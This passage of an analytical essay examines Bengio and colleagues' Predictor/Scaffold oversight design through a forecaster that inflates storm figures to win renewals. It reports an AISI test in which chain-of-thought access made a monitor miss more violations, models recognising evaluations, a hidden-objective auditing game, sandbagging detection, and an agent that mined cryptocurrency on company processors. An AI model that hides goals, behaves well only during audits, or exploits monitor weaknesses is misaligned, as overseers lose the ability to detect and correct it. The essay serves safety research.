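Even a forecast that falls exactly on the renewal threshold can be innocent. Suppose maintenance halves the chance of failure, and the operator does it only if the forecast is at least 0.15. On a day with a storm probability of 0.60, the chance of failure is 0.20 without maintenance and 0.10 with it. No forecast can match the true chance of failure, because a forecast of 0.15 or more lowers that chance to 0.10 and any lower forecast leaves it at 0.20.

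For cases like this, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold, the inspectable code that decides what to release, to choose the figure closest to correct. Here that is 0.15, which is off by 0.05. The same rule gives 0.15 on every day when the storm probability is above 0.60. An auditor would see repeated forecasts just high enough to win a renewal, although the rule would give the same number without a contract. To clear the system, the auditor would have to check that Storm matched the weather and that changing only the renewal rule left the forecasts unchanged.

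Agents in the model can also be used to distort it. Bengio and colleagues consider a Predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the evidence justifies when explaining its data. An auditor who accepts every mention of an agent as honest modelling could miss this, so auditors have to check whether the evidence supports the weight the agent receives.

### How well monitors and auditors do

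Some unwanted behaviour is obvious from its effects. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes a case that Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025, in which one of the company's AI agents connected to an outside address and mined cryptocurrency on company processors. The security department caught it without having to interpret the agent's reasoning. An overestimated storm doesn't set off an alarm, so someone has to judge whether the stated value is reasonable.

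A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that giving a monitor more to read can make its judgement worse. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given the full chain of thought.

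According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. It may have done worse because the chain of thought contained plausible reasons for the violations and the monitor accepted them. If there were only a few dozen records, the real difference could be much smaller or larger. The simulation also involved no real systems.

The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. But the monitor belonged to the same family in both conditions, so shared blind spots could explain the decline only if they mainly affected how the monitor read the reasoning.

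The monitor might also have raised fewer false alarms when it saw the reasoning, since Exame doesn't report that rate. This probably wouldn't make up for the missed violations. On OpenAI's measure, which multiplies the share of violations caught by the share of honest records cleared, the two conditions could be equal only if the monitor had cleared no more than about 60 per cent of the honest records from actions alone:

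0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49 × 1.

In OpenAI's broader tests, by contrast, monitors usually did better when they could read the reasoning. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, adds that giving a weak monitor more computation helped it monitor a strong agent, especially when the monitor could read the chain of thought. The institute's result covers one monitor in one simulation, so it doesn't overturn these findings, but it does show that access to the reasoning can sometimes make monitoring worse.

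A developer could run both kinds of monitor and investigate whenever either one flagged something. In the institute's test, this would have missed no more than 19 per cent of the violations, but it would have raised more false alarms. The equivalent for a causal bottleneck is to compare the value of Storm with weather records without first reading the system's explanation for that value.

Detection rates from staged tests may not hold in ordinary use. Exame also describes a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The models did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a forecaster's encoder could distinguish audits from ordinary days, it might report Storm accurately only during audits.

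In audits of models with planted objectives, investigators look for an unknown goal instead of checking for a known kind of violation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score outputs during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed. In December 2025, AISI published its own auditing game, which evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

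Marks and colleagues audited an ordinary language model, so we can't infer from their results how well people would recognise a goal from a bottleneck's variables. A comparable test would plant a preference for renewals in some forecasters but not others, and ask auditors to tell them apart. The 2025 audit does suggest that auditors should see more than the bottleneck. If the training records showed that a developer had kept whichever forecaster won the most contracts, an auditor would know to look at renewal days.

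### Does serious harm need many distortions?

Bengio and colleagues argue that few Predictors would have the coordinated or very large errors that serious harm requires. They don't rely on readers to catch every distortion. Their examples of serious harm include a system escaping human oversight and a single actor accumulating too much power.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the Scaffold's checks in place, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system never answers and 2 in 1,000 if the Predictor is used. The log-odds rise by 0.69, so the Predictor is dangerous if the limit is 0.5.

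The probability that training produces such a Predictor is again at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest dangerous share at any level of error before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Suppose we sort the Predictors into narrow bands by training error. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its original share, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed that limit. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

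For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for safety. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require a wrong judgement on 100 replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same network weights produce every answer. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it underrate the harm in slow, flattering conversations. That flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would then be at least one in a million. Similarly, "add 0.20 to Storm when the contract is due" is one simple rule, however many forecasts it distorts.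 I think this is the weakest point in the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

A flaw that affects many answers should at least make the Predictor less accurate, and training penalises inaccuracy. If the honest storm probability is always 0.20, its average squared error is 0.16. Adding 0.20 to the forecast every day raises the error to 0.20, a quarter more. But adding it on only 1 per cent of days raises the error to 0.1604, and training could easily leave such a small increase uncorrected.

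To limit this problem, the design requires training to give enough weight to questions about harm. Suppose those questions have 5 per cent of the weight, and the average squared difference between the Predictor's answers and the honest ones is 0.001 overall. The average on the harm questions is then at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. The Predictor could still be wrong by 0.5 on 8 per cent of them.

The case for a small C_bad rests mainly on consequence-invariant training, but the theorem only requires C_bad to be finite. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band at the start, and training always produces a dangerous one, then C_bad is a billion and the bound is 1, which is true but rules nothing out.

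The argument also has a limited scope. The forecaster can win a renewal with only one inflated storm probability, so the rarity of coordinated errors gives little protection against its goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse an honest Predictor. They also measure danger by the Bayesian posterior, which may underrate a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

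Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly might not be safe, because many small risks can add up. Suppose the Scaffold releases any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01. If 1,000 releases each raised them by almost that much, and the increases added up, the chance of harm could rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 96 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would have to rule this out, perhaps by dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases. If a total budget of 0.5 were divided equally among 1,000 releases, each could add at most 0.0005 to the log-odds.

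Researchers could more easily show that R_shell is too large than that it is small. Bengio and colleagues propose training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute a claim that they are rare. But if researchers sampled 3,000 at random from one error band and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 Predictors in that band were dangerous. The search also assumes that researchers would recognise a dangerous Predictor, so the bound can't fully replace a reliable goal detector.
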